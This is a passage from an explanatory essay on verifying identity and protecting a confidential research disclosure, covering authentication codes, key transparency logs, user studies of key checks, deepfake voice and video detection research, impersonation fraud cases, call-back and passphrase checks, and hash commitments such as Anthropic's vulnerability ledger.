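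Vaudenay proved a similar result for a general version of this exchange, in which each side contributes a random number and the code combines the two. If the commitment scheme is secure, an attacker with one attempt at a *k*-bit code succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻ᵏ. More attempts improve the attacker's odds. If Ruth and Daniel restart the call whenever the codes don't match, ten attempts at a six-digit code give Mallory about one chance in 100,000. Voicemail is riskier, because Mallory might delay a recorded code and use it in a later exchange. Ten exchanges on each side then give her up to 100 pairs of codes that could match, and up to about one chance in 10,000.

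Vaudenay calculated that two people who allow three tries need to compare only 15 bits, or five digits, to be as safe as a cash machine with a four-digit PIN. A network of a million users, each running the exchange about a thousand times, needs 50 bits to keep the chance of fooling a particular user near one in a thousand.

These odds apply only if the software is correct. *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (2017) tested the most common apps that use ZRTP and found a serious flaw that let an attacker listen in even when the callers compared their codes correctly. Ruth must also be hearing the real Daniel. Zimmermann and colleagues warned in 2011 against accepting a code from a robot voice, because an attacker could easily forge one. Voice cloning now creates the same problem for human voices.

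### Trust on first use and the web of trust

Most people never compare keys, so many programs rely on trust on first use. SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, stores the key it receives on the first connection and warns the user if a different one appears later. If nobody interfered with the first connection, the key can't be swapped unnoticed afterwards. Zimmermann and colleagues write that this assumption "seems to work most of the time in the SSH world".

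ZRTP strengthens the check by having each phone save some secret material from a call and mix it into the next one. An attacker who intercepted the first call has to intercept every later call too. If she misses one, the phones detect that their saved secrets differ, and she can't intercept another call without triggering a warning.

Trust on first use suits people who will talk for years about ordinary things, but it is a poor fit for Ruth because she may describe her method in the first conversation.

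PGP users have tried to solve the first-contact problem by vouching for one another's keys. Suppose Ruth's former supervisor, Miriam, checked Daniel's key at a conference and signed it with her own. Ruth already has Miriam's key, so she can verify the signature and accept Daniel's key without meeting him. Many such signatures form a web of trust that doesn't depend on a company to vouch for keys.

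Ruth has to judge how careful Miriam was, though, and she may not have a contact like Miriam. *CONIKS (KEY TRANSPARENCY)*, a set of slides, cites studies that found the system unintuitive and error-prone. The system also leaks private information. If people publish their signatures, anyone can see who has vouched for whom. A new signature connecting an unknown researcher to a laboratory's safety lead is the sort of metadata Ruth wants to avoid creating.

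### How a key transparency log exposes a false key

A central directory is easier to use than a web of trust, but its users have to trust whoever runs it. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed a directory that lets users detect cheating by its operator, an approach known as key transparency.

The operator arranges all the usernames and keys in a tree of hashes. Each user's entry at the bottom has a hash that depends on their name and keys. Each point higher up holds a hash of the two below it, so changing any entry changes the single hash at the top, called the root. At regular intervals, the operator signs the current root together with a hash of the previous signed root, so the signed roots form a chain.

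When Ruth looks up Daniel, the server sends his key and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. Her app recomputes the root and checks that it matches the signed one. For a billion users, the path has only about 30 steps.

If the operator wants Ruth to use Mallory's key instead of Daniel's, it could put the false key in the directory that everyone sees. But Daniel's app regularly looks up his entry, so it would find a key it never created and alert him.

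The operator could also keep two directories, and show Ruth one with Mallory's key and Daniel one with his real key. The two directories have different roots. Because every snapshot contains a hash of the one before, the two chains can never rejoin, and the operator has to keep showing each person their own version forever. Anyone who obtains signed roots from both chains for the same date can prove that the operator cheated.

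Someone therefore has to compare the roots. In CONIKS, users' apps, other providers and independent auditors all do. An app would download less than 20 kilobytes a day to monitor its own user's entry. Melara and colleagues acknowledge that the system exposes an attack only after it has begun, and can't deter an operator who doesn't mind being caught.

WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal all run such logs in 2026. Facebook's Messenger does too, as Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) announced.

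| Service | Log in use since | Who checks that everyone sees the same log |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2023 | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company |
| iMessage | Late 2023, for people who turn it on | Users' devices and, at launch, an internal Apple auditor |
| Messenger | November 2025 | Cloudflare |
| Signal | August 2026 | Signal, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits |

iMessage and Signal differ in how much they depend on auditors. iMessage devices include a hash of the log in a small share of their encrypted messages, so two people who message each other can detect whether Apple's servers have shown them different versions. Signal relies on three auditors, who check each addition and promise to sign only one version of the log, and its app requires recent signatures from all three. Trail of Bits (2026) calculates that a malicious server could show people different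 versions for at most a week before their apps displayed warnings.

A week is a short delay for a system that protects millions of ordinary conversations. But Ruth can send her half page in a second, so if she relied on the log alone, she might learn of the attack several days after Mallory had read the method.

Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) argue in *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* that a few auditors are also a weak point, because someone could pressure them or break into their systems. They built a version of Signal for Android in which some ordinary messages carry 119 extra bytes about the log. In a simulation with 12,000 users, only a fifth of whom took part, the apps found evidence of a split log within about five minutes. The method can't immediately detect a split that begins when a person registers.

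A log also won't show a problem when the thief has taken over Daniel's account, because the key then belongs to whoever controls the account. Yen notes that Signal's automatic check requires the other person's phone number. If Ruth is a stranger who knows only Daniel's username, she has to compare safety numbers instead.

### Whether people complete the comparison

*Is that you, Alice?* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tested whether pairs of friends could check their keys. One friend had to get a credit card number from the other, and both had to make sure they were really talking to each other and that nobody else could read the messages. Each pair tried WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger.

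Twelve pairs received only this general warning. They completed the key comparison in 14% of their attempts, and only two pairs ever managed it. The other pairs recognised a friend's face on video, listened to their voice or asked questions that only the friend could answer. These methods can confirm that the friend is on the line, but they can't rule out that someone else is too. If Mallory intercepts the call and relays everything, Ruth will still see the real Daniel and hear correct answers.

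Another 24 pairs first read a few slides explaining that each person has a key and that both people should see the same one. They succeeded 79% of the time overall, with 96% on Viber, 79% on WhatsApp and 63% on Messenger. Even with this help, the check took about 11 minutes on average, and they spent most of that time on the comparison after finding the right screen.

The 79% figure overstates how secure the checks were. Many pairs sent the digits through the chat they were supposed to be checking, where a man in the middle could have replaced them. On WhatsApp, at most 13 of the 24 pairs used what the researchers considered a secure method, such as scanning a QR code in person, and on Messenger at most eight did. Viber did better because it showed the key only during a call made from the verification screen. That call also runs through the app, but an attacker would have had to imitate a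 friend's voice reading different digits, which was much harder in 2017 than it is now.

Vaziripour and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Schröder and colleagues, Assal and colleagues, and Herzberg and Leibowitz.

| Experiment | Apps | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaziripour and colleagues, general warning | WhatsApp, Viber, Messenger | 12 pairs | 14% of attempts succeeded |
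| Vaziripour and colleagues, told to compare keys | The same three | 24 pairs | 79% succeeded |
| Schröder and colleagues | Signal | 28 computer scientists | 7 succeeded (25%) |
| Assal and colleagues | ChatSecure | 20 | 20% succeeded with a fingerprint, 30% with a QR code and 85% with a shared secret |
| Herzberg and Leibowitz | WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram, Signal | 39 | Most failed at first, and about three-quarters succeeded after more instruction |

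The experiments were small, and the apps have changed since then. Everyone in the 2017 study was between 18 and 34, and most were students. The study also measured whether people carried out the comparison, which is easier than noticing one wrong digit in 60. Vaziripour and colleagues describe separate research on fingerprints in which people often compared only part of the string.

Still, the large difference between the two groups in 2017 suggests that the main obstacle was that people didn't know the comparison existed or mattered. Ruth and Daniel can avoid this by agreeing beforehand to compare keys. The general public probably won't do that, which is the best argument for logs that work in the background. Meta (2023) presented WhatsApp's log as a first check for everyone, not as a replacement for scanning a code, and advised people to compare manually if the automatic check fails.

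### What a changed-key warning means

Six months later, Ruth sees a notice in Signal that her safety number with Daniel has changed. This means her app has received a different key for his account, but she can't tell why from the notice.

The usual reason for the warning is that Daniel has a new phone or has reinstalled the app. If Ruth has 60 contacts who each replace their phone every three years, and half of those replacements trigger a warning, she will see about ten harmless warnings a year. After 50 of them, she may tap past one that isn't harmless. In Schröder's experiment, four of the 28 participants clicked through the warning.

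The same message would appear if Mallory had begun to intercept the chat, or if someone had taken over Daniel's account and registered it on another phone. Ruth's app can't distinguish these cases. A log doesn't help Ruth much either because, as Yen explains, a false entry looks to her just like a real change of key. Daniel's own app is better able to detect the false entry.

The absence of a warning doesn't prove that a conversation is secure. If Mallory was intercepting it from the start, the key never changed. A device that an attacker has linked to Daniel's account uses the account's existing key, so the safety number stays the same. Malicious software on his phone doesn't change the number either.

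Ruth can make the warning harder to overlook by marking Daniel's safety number as verified after they compare it. If the number later changes, Signal requires her to approve the change before she can send him another message. It also won't resend undelivered messages under the new key, so if she sent a description of the method while Daniel's phone was offline, it won't automatically go to an impostor.

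When the warning appears, Ruth should stop sending anything sensitive and compare the new number with Daniel in person or on a call, even if he has bought a new phone. She shouldn't ask in the chat whether he has, because Mallory would say yes. If the numbers differ, Ruth and Daniel should stop using that chat. The call is useful only if Ruth can tell that the person who answers is Daniel.

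## Checking that a caller is the right person

Suppose a man answers Ruth's call, reads out a safety number that matches hers and asks to hear about the method. Ruth can conclude from the match that nobody is intercepting their messages, but the man may not be Daniel. Even if he is, someone may be forcing him to talk to her, or he may be unable to promise that his laboratory will keep the method confidential.

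### Identity, coercion and authority

An impostor's account would have a valid key too, so Ruth needs other evidence that she is talking to Daniel.

Proof of identity can't rule out coercion. If someone is threatening Daniel, Ruth will still hear his real voice and see his real face, and he can answer any question about his past.

Authority is a separate problem. Daniel might have left the laboratory last month, or he might lead its safety research without being allowed to sign a confidentiality agreement. He could sincerely promise something that his employer won't honour.

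Most people check identity by listening to the caller's voice or looking at their face, and AI has made both much less reliable.

### Experiments with cloned voices

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. The service needed only each person's recorded answers to two prompts.

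In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of the pairs from one real speaker, 83% of the pairs from a real speaker and their voice clone, and 11% of the pairs from two real people with similar voices.

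Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The results of the first experiment show roughly how strong the evidence is when a caller sounds like the right person. Suppose Ruth's former supervisor, Miriam, who knows Daniel, gets a call from someone who says he is Daniel and sounds right to her. To update her estimate, she multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by the chance that the real Daniel would sound right to her, divided by the chance that an impostor would. This multiplier is 100/11, or about 9, for a human impostor with a similar voice, and 100/83, or about 1.2, for a voice clone.

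| Miriam's estimate before hearing the voice | After, if an impostor would use his own similar voice | After, if an impostor would use a clone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% likely to be Daniel | 50% | 12% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

A familiar voice used to be fairly good evidence of a caller's identity, but it now barely changes the odds if an impostor might have a voice clone. A voice that sounds wrong is more informative, because listeners rarely judged two clips of the same real speaker to be different people. These calculations are rough because they apply median results to one listener.

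Miriam might do better than the listeners in the experiment, who didn't know the speakers. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people who heard a digital character speak with a familiar person's cloned voice often recognised the person but noticed differences. But on a real call, Miriam could easily blame such differences on a bad connection or a cold.

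Listening for signs of AI doesn't help much either. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short scam calls to 22 people. Human speakers and AI voices read the same four scripts, in calm and urgent versions. On average, listeners classified 37.5% of the clips correctly. Most mistook six of the eight AI clips for human speech and five of the eight human clips for AI. They often relied on pauses and filler words, which the researchers had written into the scripts for both human and AI speakers. The experiment used only two AI voices, neither of them a clone of a particular person, so the score doesn't show that people generally do worse than guessing. However, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that unaided listeners are unreliable across recent studies.

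Brief training may not help people identify artificial voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that training changed listeners' brain responses to these voices but did not make listeners better at identifying them.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking and asking open-ended questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. But the clones in these experiments only read prepared text. An impostor can now speak naturally while software changes his voice. Bhatti and colleagues also describe earlier research on AI systems that carry out whole scam conversations.

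### Experiments with faked video

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos with sound from each of two older collections. Half of the videos in each set were fake. On first viewing, people correctly classified 63% of one set and 60% of the other. The researchers told them the right answer after each video, then showed them the same videos again in a new order. Accuracy rose to only 68% for both sets. People also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

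Training would probably help Ruth less than the improvement suggests, because some participants could have remembered particular videos. In earlier research, automatic detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the first set. They could help on a video call, but a detector that works on old recordings may miss a new kind of fake.

Knowing someone's face doesn't necessarily help people spot a fake. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed people silent clips, including real videos of celebrities, fakes and real videos of look-alikes. Viewers accepted 27% of all the fakes and 32% of those that showed familiar people, but they identified the look-alikes 95% of the time. As with voices, people were much better at rejecting a similar-looking person than a computer-generated copy. However, familiarity with a celebrity is different from knowing a colleague, and a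 silent clip gives viewers less to judge by than a conversation does.

Ruth can ask a caller to do something that might disrupt a faked video, such as turning sideways or moving a hand in front of their face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested on-camera challenges against live face-swapping software in 108 sessions, but with only six volunteers and two programs. A successful head turn doesn't prove that the caller is genuine, and developers can improve their software to handle whatever test becomes popular.

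### How four impersonations worked

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. The employee stopped doubting after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. The employee transferred about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

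The employee treated the call as independent confirmation of the message, although the same criminals controlled both. The familiar faces also made it seem that several people were confirming the message. According to the police, the criminals had prepared the video in advance and hardly interacted with the employee, so an unexpected question might have exposed them.

In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contact foreign ministers and American politicians. The impostor's Signal account had the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which looked like an official email address, but Signal lets users choose any display name. The impostor left voicemails for at least two people, which gave the recipients no chance to ask questions.

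In November 2026, US prosecutors described a more elaborate scheme when they announced charges against three men accused of stealing about $129 million from companies. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group often emailed someone in a company's accounting department, posing as the chief executive and asking for help with a confidential transaction. They then held a phone or video call using an AI copy of the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm. The group impersonated the lawyer too, and told the employee where to send the money.

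The lawyer seemed to confirm the story, but the employee had met him only through the person whose story needed checking. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), one defendant had a handwritten script for the lawyer's calls, with language meant to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues. A colleague could have phoned the real executive. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the scheme ran from 2024 to 2026 and that the United States was still seeking the men's extradition. No court has yet tested the allegations.

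The attackers who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also used a false identity, but they didn't need to impersonate a real person. Constantin (2026) gives the company's account in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his job and colleagues. In September, they posed as a project director at a company that did not exist and approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, they asked him to download a coding test that contained malicious software.

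The attackers later used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' systems. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

The job applicant needed evidence from a source outside the company that the company existed. Recognising a voice or face would not have helped him, because there was no real executive to compare with the man on the screen. Daniel has the same problem with Ruth, because an intelligence service could invent an independent researcher with a website, a few plausible papers and an alarming result.

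### How common impersonation is

The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $26,000 per complaint. Some scammers appeared in fake police uniforms or built imitation government offices. The figures cover all impersonation of police and government officials, but not of executives or relatives, and they exclude victims who never complained. The FBI does not say how many cases involved AI.

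*Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of corporate security chiefs reported a deepfake attempt on an employee by phone within a year, and 36% reported one by video. These figures count companies that noticed at least one attempt, successful or not, so they don't measure an individual employee's risk. Companies also can't always tell whether a caller used AI.

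### Caller ID and supplied contact details

The number shown on a ringing phone comes from the caller's side of the network. Some internet calling services let customers choose that number, so a criminal can make a call appear to come from a colleague's office. US phone companies now add digital signatures to many calls to make this harder, but even a genuine number doesn't identify the person using the phone.

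Contact details in a message are unreliable for checking who sent it, because an impostor could have supplied them. Suppose an email from "Daniel" ends with "Call my office if you want to check this", followed by a number. If an impostor wrote the email, the number could reach someone he hired to pose as the laboratory's receptionist. A link to a staff page has the same problem, because he could have built the page.

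The FBI advises people to contact an agency through its official, publicly available details, never through those the caller supplies. In *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, Markovic (2026) quotes Max Gannon of the security firm Cofense, who similarly recommends pausing and checking with "a source you find yourself". Ruth should type the laboratory's web address herself, because an advertisement above the search results could lead to a copy of the site. A person familiar with the Binance case told Reuters that the first engineer had found the malicious tool through such an advertisement.

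### Calling back

Ruth can end the suspicious call and dial a number for Daniel that she obtained earlier. The network will connect her to whoever controls that number, so an impostor who only faked the caller ID won't receive her call. The person who answers can tell her whether he made the first call.

Calling back is quick and works against both a voice clone and a face swap. It fails if the impostor supplied the number, perhaps months earlier. It also fails if a criminal persuades the phone company to move Daniel's number to a new SIM card, or if an insider redirects his office line. Calling a different number, such as the laboratory's switchboard, protects against the theft of his mobile number.

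Ruth should hang up even if the caller gives a common excuse, such as that Daniel is travelling, his office line is broken, or the matter can't wait. Knowing who is asking is worth a two-minute delay, even when the matter is urgent.

### A phrase agreed in person

If Ruth and Daniel meet, they can choose a secret phrase to use on later calls. In December 2024, the FBI recommended that families do this to guard against voice clones. Someone who copies Daniel's voice still won't know the phrase, and neither will someone who steals his phone, if he never wrote it down. If the phrase is two words chosen at random from a list of 2,000, a caller who gets one guess has a one in four million chance of getting it right.

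People tend to choose predictable phrases, such as a pet's name, or forget them before they need them. If a caller asks, "What's our phrase?" and Ruth answers, she may have given it to an impostor. She and Daniel can each say one of the two words, but whoever speaks first still risks giving away half the phrase.

Someone who is on the phone to both Ruth and Daniel can defeat their shared phrase. Suppose Mallory calls Ruth pretending to be Daniel, and calls Daniel pretending to be Ruth. When Ruth says "copper", Mallory repeats it to Daniel, who answers "lantern", and Mallory repeats that to Ruth. Calling back makes this harder, because Mallory can't simply place both calls. Ruth and Daniel should also use a new phrase each time, since someone may have recorded the last call.

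### A question only the two can answer

If Ruth and Daniel have not agreed on a phrase, she could ask the caller about something that only the two of them know. In 2024, an executive at Ferrari received a call from someone convincingly imitating the chief executive's voice. When he asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

This works best with a recent, unimportant detail that nobody wrote down. The name of a conference or a former supervisor is a poor choice because an impostor can look it up. Someone who has read Daniel's email may know much more, and an AI system can search years of messages for the answer during the call. The Binance attackers had learned about colleagues' jobs before they approached their next target, so familiarity with office life would have been weak evidence of a caller's identity.

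A genuine person may forget a trivial detail, so a wrong answer is hard to interpret. Ruth could ask another question or call back, but she shouldn't offer hints. She might also mention an event that never happened, such as a dinner in Lisbon. An impostor may play along, whereas the real Daniel would probably be confused. These checks don't work on Ruth and Daniel's first call, because they have no shared memories.

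### An introduction from a mutual acquaintance

Miriam knows both Daniel and Ruth, so she can introduce them even though they don't know each other. She can tell Daniel that Ruth was her student and tell Ruth that she met Daniel at a conference. An impostor would find it much harder to invent a researcher whom Miriam remembers supervising for four years than one she has never met.

An introduction is only as reliable as the introducer's evidence of who the person is. If Miriam introduces Daniel to Ruth but knows him only from a few emails, she may be vouching for an impostor. Someone else may also control Miriam's account, as happened to Signal users whose contacts then received messages in their names. Ruth should therefore call Miriam on a number she already has and ask how she knows Daniel.

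Ruth must also choose the introducer herself. In the scheme US prosecutors described, the fake executive introduced the fake lawyer. If "Daniel" offers a colleague to vouch for him, Ruth can't rely on that colleague's word until she has checked them separately.

The drawback of an introduction is that one more person knows Ruth and Daniel are in contact. Ruth doesn't have to tell Miriam about the method, but Miriam may reasonably wonder why Ruth wants to meet a laboratory's safety lead.

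### A signed message

If Ruth already has a trustworthy copy of Daniel's public key, she can ask the caller to sign a message. Someone who has cloned Daniel's voice or stolen his phone number can't produce his signature without his private key.

If Daniel once signed "Yes, this is me", an impostor could send Ruth that old message, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, Ruth should make up a few random words and ask for a signed reply that includes them. The impostor could still pass the request on to Daniel while posing as Ruth, so the reply should also name both people, the account they plan to use and the date. It could read, "Daniel confirms to Ruth on 5 December that this Signal account is his: copper, violin, harbour."

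A signature shows that someone used the private key, but not who. A thief who has copied the key from Daniel's laptop can sign anything, as can malicious software that waits for him to unlock the key. And if Ruth found the public key on a fake staff page, the impostor who made the page can produce signatures that pass her check.

### Meeting in person

Meeting in person defeats voice clones, face swaps, false caller ID and most relays. Ruth and Daniel can also compare their phones and agree on a phrase for future calls.

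But Ruth doesn't know Daniel's face well, and an impostor could meet her in a café with a printed badge. Meeting at the laboratory is a better check than a badge, because if she asks for Daniel at reception and a member of staff brings him down, an impostor would need inside help or a convincing fake office. Daniel can look at Ruth's passport, but that confirms only her name and photograph, not that she did the research or has no undisclosed employer.

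A meeting can also be dangerous if one person chooses an isolated place and the other can't be sure who will be there. The laboratory's reception is safer than a stranger's hotel room, even if the stranger says the meeting must be secret.

### Checking for coercion and authority

Ruth and Daniel can agree on a second phrase that means "someone is forcing me to say this". It should sound ordinary, like a question about Ruth's sister, so that an attacker in the room doesn't notice it. They also need to decide what Ruth will do if she hears it. She might invent a technical problem, end the call and contact the laboratory's security team.

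The phrase fails if Daniel is too frightened to use it or the attacker has learned it. A delay gives some protection without a code. If Ruth never sends sensitive material during the call in which someone requests it, an attacker has to control Daniel for longer, and she has time to check with someone else at the laboratory. A patient attacker could still get around the delay by threatening Daniel's family for weeks.

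Ruth should check Daniel's authority with the laboratory. Its switchboard may confirm that he still works there, and its legal department can say whether he may accept confidential material on its behalf. Ruth can ask this without describing the method. A signed agreement from the laboratory is better than Daniel's personal promise because it remains in force if he leaves.

Companies can also limit how much authority one person has. If two people must approve every large payment after checking it separately, a perfect copy of the chief executive's voice isn't enough to move the money. The rule has to apply to the real chief executive too, because if employees know that the boss sometimes makes exceptions, an impostor can ask for one.

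### How Ruth and Daniel can identify each other

Ruth and Daniel have no shared secret, and neither has a number for the other from an earlier meeting. They can combine the laboratory's published number with Miriam's introduction:

1. Ruth types in the laboratory's web address, finds the switchboard number and compares it with the one in an older public document. She calls, asks for Daniel and says only that she has a sensitive research result. They arrange to speak on Thursday at three.
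2. Ruth calls Miriam on a number she has used for years and asks for an introduction.
3. Miriam calls Daniel on a number he gave her in person at the conference. She confirms that he spoke to Ruth and expects another call, and explains how she knows her. She chooses two random words, "copper lantern", and tells Daniel.
4. Miriam tells Ruth the same two words in a separate call.
5. On Thursday, Ruth calls through the switchboard again. She says "copper" and Daniel answers "lantern".
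6. Before hanging up, they compare their Signal safety number. Later messages will then go to the account of the person on this call.

If an impostor has taken over Daniel's office line, Miriam's call to his mobile should reveal that the real Daniel knows nothing about Ruth. If the man Miriam met at the conference was the impostor, the switchboard will connect Ruth to a different Daniel, who doesn't know the words.

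Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one in 50 chance of getting past the switchboard check and a one in 20 chance of deceiving Miriam. If the two are independent, the attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of doing both. But the two checks can easily fail together. If Miriam looked up Daniel's number on the laboratory's website, one false page could defeat both checks. Malicious software on Ruth's phone could also reveal both words.

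Daniel has fewer ways to check Ruth's identity, because she has no employer with a switchboard. He can find Miriam's number on her university's website, call her there and ask about Ruth. He might also look for an old paper that lists Ruth and Miriam as authors, which would give him a link to Ruth's past that she didn't supply.

Ruth should make these checks easy for Daniel and take it as a good sign if he spends a week checking her story. The FBI warns that scammers often urge their targets to tell nobody, so a stranger who asks Daniel to keep a secret from his colleagues will sound like a scammer. She can ask him to protect the details of her method but encourage him to tell the security team that she called.

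The checks still can't show that Daniel is acting freely or has authority to keep the method confidential. Ruth can settle the question of his authority with the laboratory's legal department, then take the train and meet him at reception. They can then choose their own phrases, including one to signal coercion, so that they no longer need Miriam. Miriam can tell Daniel who Ruth is, but she can't tell him whether the method works because she hasn't seen it.

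## Proving a result without revealing it

Before Ruth describes her method, she may want evidence that she had it first, and Daniel may want some sign that it works. Cryptography has a tool for dating a secret that takes little effort, and one for proving facts about it that takes much more.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment is a published digest that commits its publisher to a text without revealing it. Once the text is released, anyone can check it against the digest. Let *m* be the finding, *r* a long random number and *H* a hash function such as SHA-256.

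1. Ruth writes *m*, the half page that describes her method, and saves it.
2. Her computer generates *r*, a random number of 256 bits, written as 64 characters.
3. She puts *r* in front of *m*, computes the digest *H*(*r*, *m*), and publishes it somewhere with a date she can't alter, such as a newspaper notice.
4. A year later, she releases *r* and *m*. Anyone can compute the digest again and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

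Ruth can't swap in a better method during that year, because she would need a second text with the same digest. The length of *r* also has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise she could move the boundary between the two parts, because "47" followed by "10 steps" is the same string as "4" followed by "710 steps".

The random number *r* protects short or predictable texts. Suppose Ruth leaves it out and commits to one sentence of the recipe, which names a setting, its value and a number of steps. A rival who has read her papers can think of 200 likely settings, 500 values and 100 step counts, or ten million possible sentences in all. A laptop that computes a million hashes per second can try them all in ten seconds, and a match reveals the recipe. If Ruth had committed to "yes" or "no", the rival would need at most two tries. With *r* included, the rival would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ random numbers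 for each sentence, which is infeasible. Ruth has to keep *r* secret until the release, and if she loses it she can't open the commitment.

Readers commenting on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a blog post from April 2026, recalled that scientists used to commit to a result without revealing it by publishing an anagram. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a scrambled Latin phrase and decoded it two years later. Anagrams make weak commitments because the same letters can spell more than one sentence. Johannes Kepler, for example, rearranged Galileo's announcement about Saturn into a claim that Mars had two moons.

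### What a commitment proves

A commitment proves that the text existed by the date the commitment was published. The text could still be false or trivial, and Ruth could have copied it from a colleague's notebook.

She could also cheat by publishing many commitments and opening only one. With 64 digests, she could cover every combination of winners in six tennis matches, then open the correct one and appear to have predicted all six results. A reader who sees one correct prediction should ask how many other commitments she made.

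Commitments can provide evidence of what was shared in an unrecorded conversation. When Ruth and Daniel meet, he can read her page, check its digest and sign a dated note that contains only the digest. If they later disagree about what she told him, she can show *r* and *m* to a mediator.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic uses its Claude models to find vulnerabilities in open-source software. While the maintainers work on a fix, it keeps the details private but publishes a commitment to each finding. Its ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

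Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check the digest of a finding. The company records the details of the finding in a document with a fixed format, so that everyone who hashes it gets the same result, and uses SHA-3-512 to compute a digest of 512 bits, or 128 hexadecimal characters. The public sees more as the finding moves towards disclosure.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
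|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The digest and the commitment date |
| After the report goes out | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of bug, with a link to the committed document |

Anthropic never removes a digest. If it retracts a finding, or learns that someone had already reported the bug, it marks the entry "withdrawn". Editing the details produces a new digest and a new entry, and the old entry is marked withdrawn. An entry withdrawn before its release appears struck through, with only its digest and date. One withdrawn later keeps its identifier and gets a withdrawal date and, where Anthropic recorded it, a reason. Anthropic uses a separate label, "duplicate", for a bug that matches another of its own findings.

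Keeping every digest makes the tennis trick harder, because readers can count the entries that were never opened. But if Anthropic withdrew an entry before its release, readers can't check what it contained and have to trust the company's explanation for withdrawing it.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-WG9N02WM · libjxl* (2026) is an example of a completed entry. It concerns libjxl, a JPEG XL image library that reserved too little memory when encoding images with more than eight bits of depth. Anthropic committed to the finding on 9 April, the day the maintainers received the report. The maintainers released a fix on 30 June, and Anthropic published the committed document on 17 August. Anyone can hash the document to confirm that Anthropic didn't improve its description or change its severity rating after seeing the fix.

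This check covers only the committed document's contents. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-YMN2QG55 · libjxl* (2026), the web page explains the cause of a second bug, but the committed document's field for technical details is empty. According to its description, the log was too sparse to locate the fault. The digest therefore proves that Anthropic had recorded a memory bug in libjxl, but not that the company understood the cause on the commitment date.

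Anthropic's scheme does not appear to use a random number like *r*. The company's list of the document's contents doesn't include one, and neither do these two documents. Instead, anyone testing guesses about an unopened entry has to get the other fields exactly right. These include an identifier ending in eight characters, apparently drawn from a set of 32, and a creation time given to the second. If the characters are random, they allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. Even an attacker who knew the right day would then need about three years at a billion hashes per second to test a single guess at the remaining text, and that guess would have to match the text exactly, including the punctuation.

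That is probably enough for most entries. But someone who learned the identifier and creation time from a leaked email would only have to guess the text, and some of the committed titles are as short as "Heap-buffer-overflow in libjxl". A 256-bit random field would remove the problem and be easy to add.

Anthropic says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the digest. An outsider who wants firm evidence of when an entry existed should keep a dated copy of the ledger.

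About three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still closed. Garrity also noticed that the ledger didn't include the one numbered vulnerability from Anthropic's original announcement. Anthropic's dashboard listed that vulnerability by November. Readers can't learn anything about the quality of a finding from its commitment until someone opens the commitment.

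### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Ruth's commitment can't show Daniel that her method works. For that she would need a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In the earlier example of an encrypted call, Ruth's phone chose the secret number 6 and sent 8, the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. Suppose Ruth wants to prove to Daniel that she knows the secret number that produced the 8.

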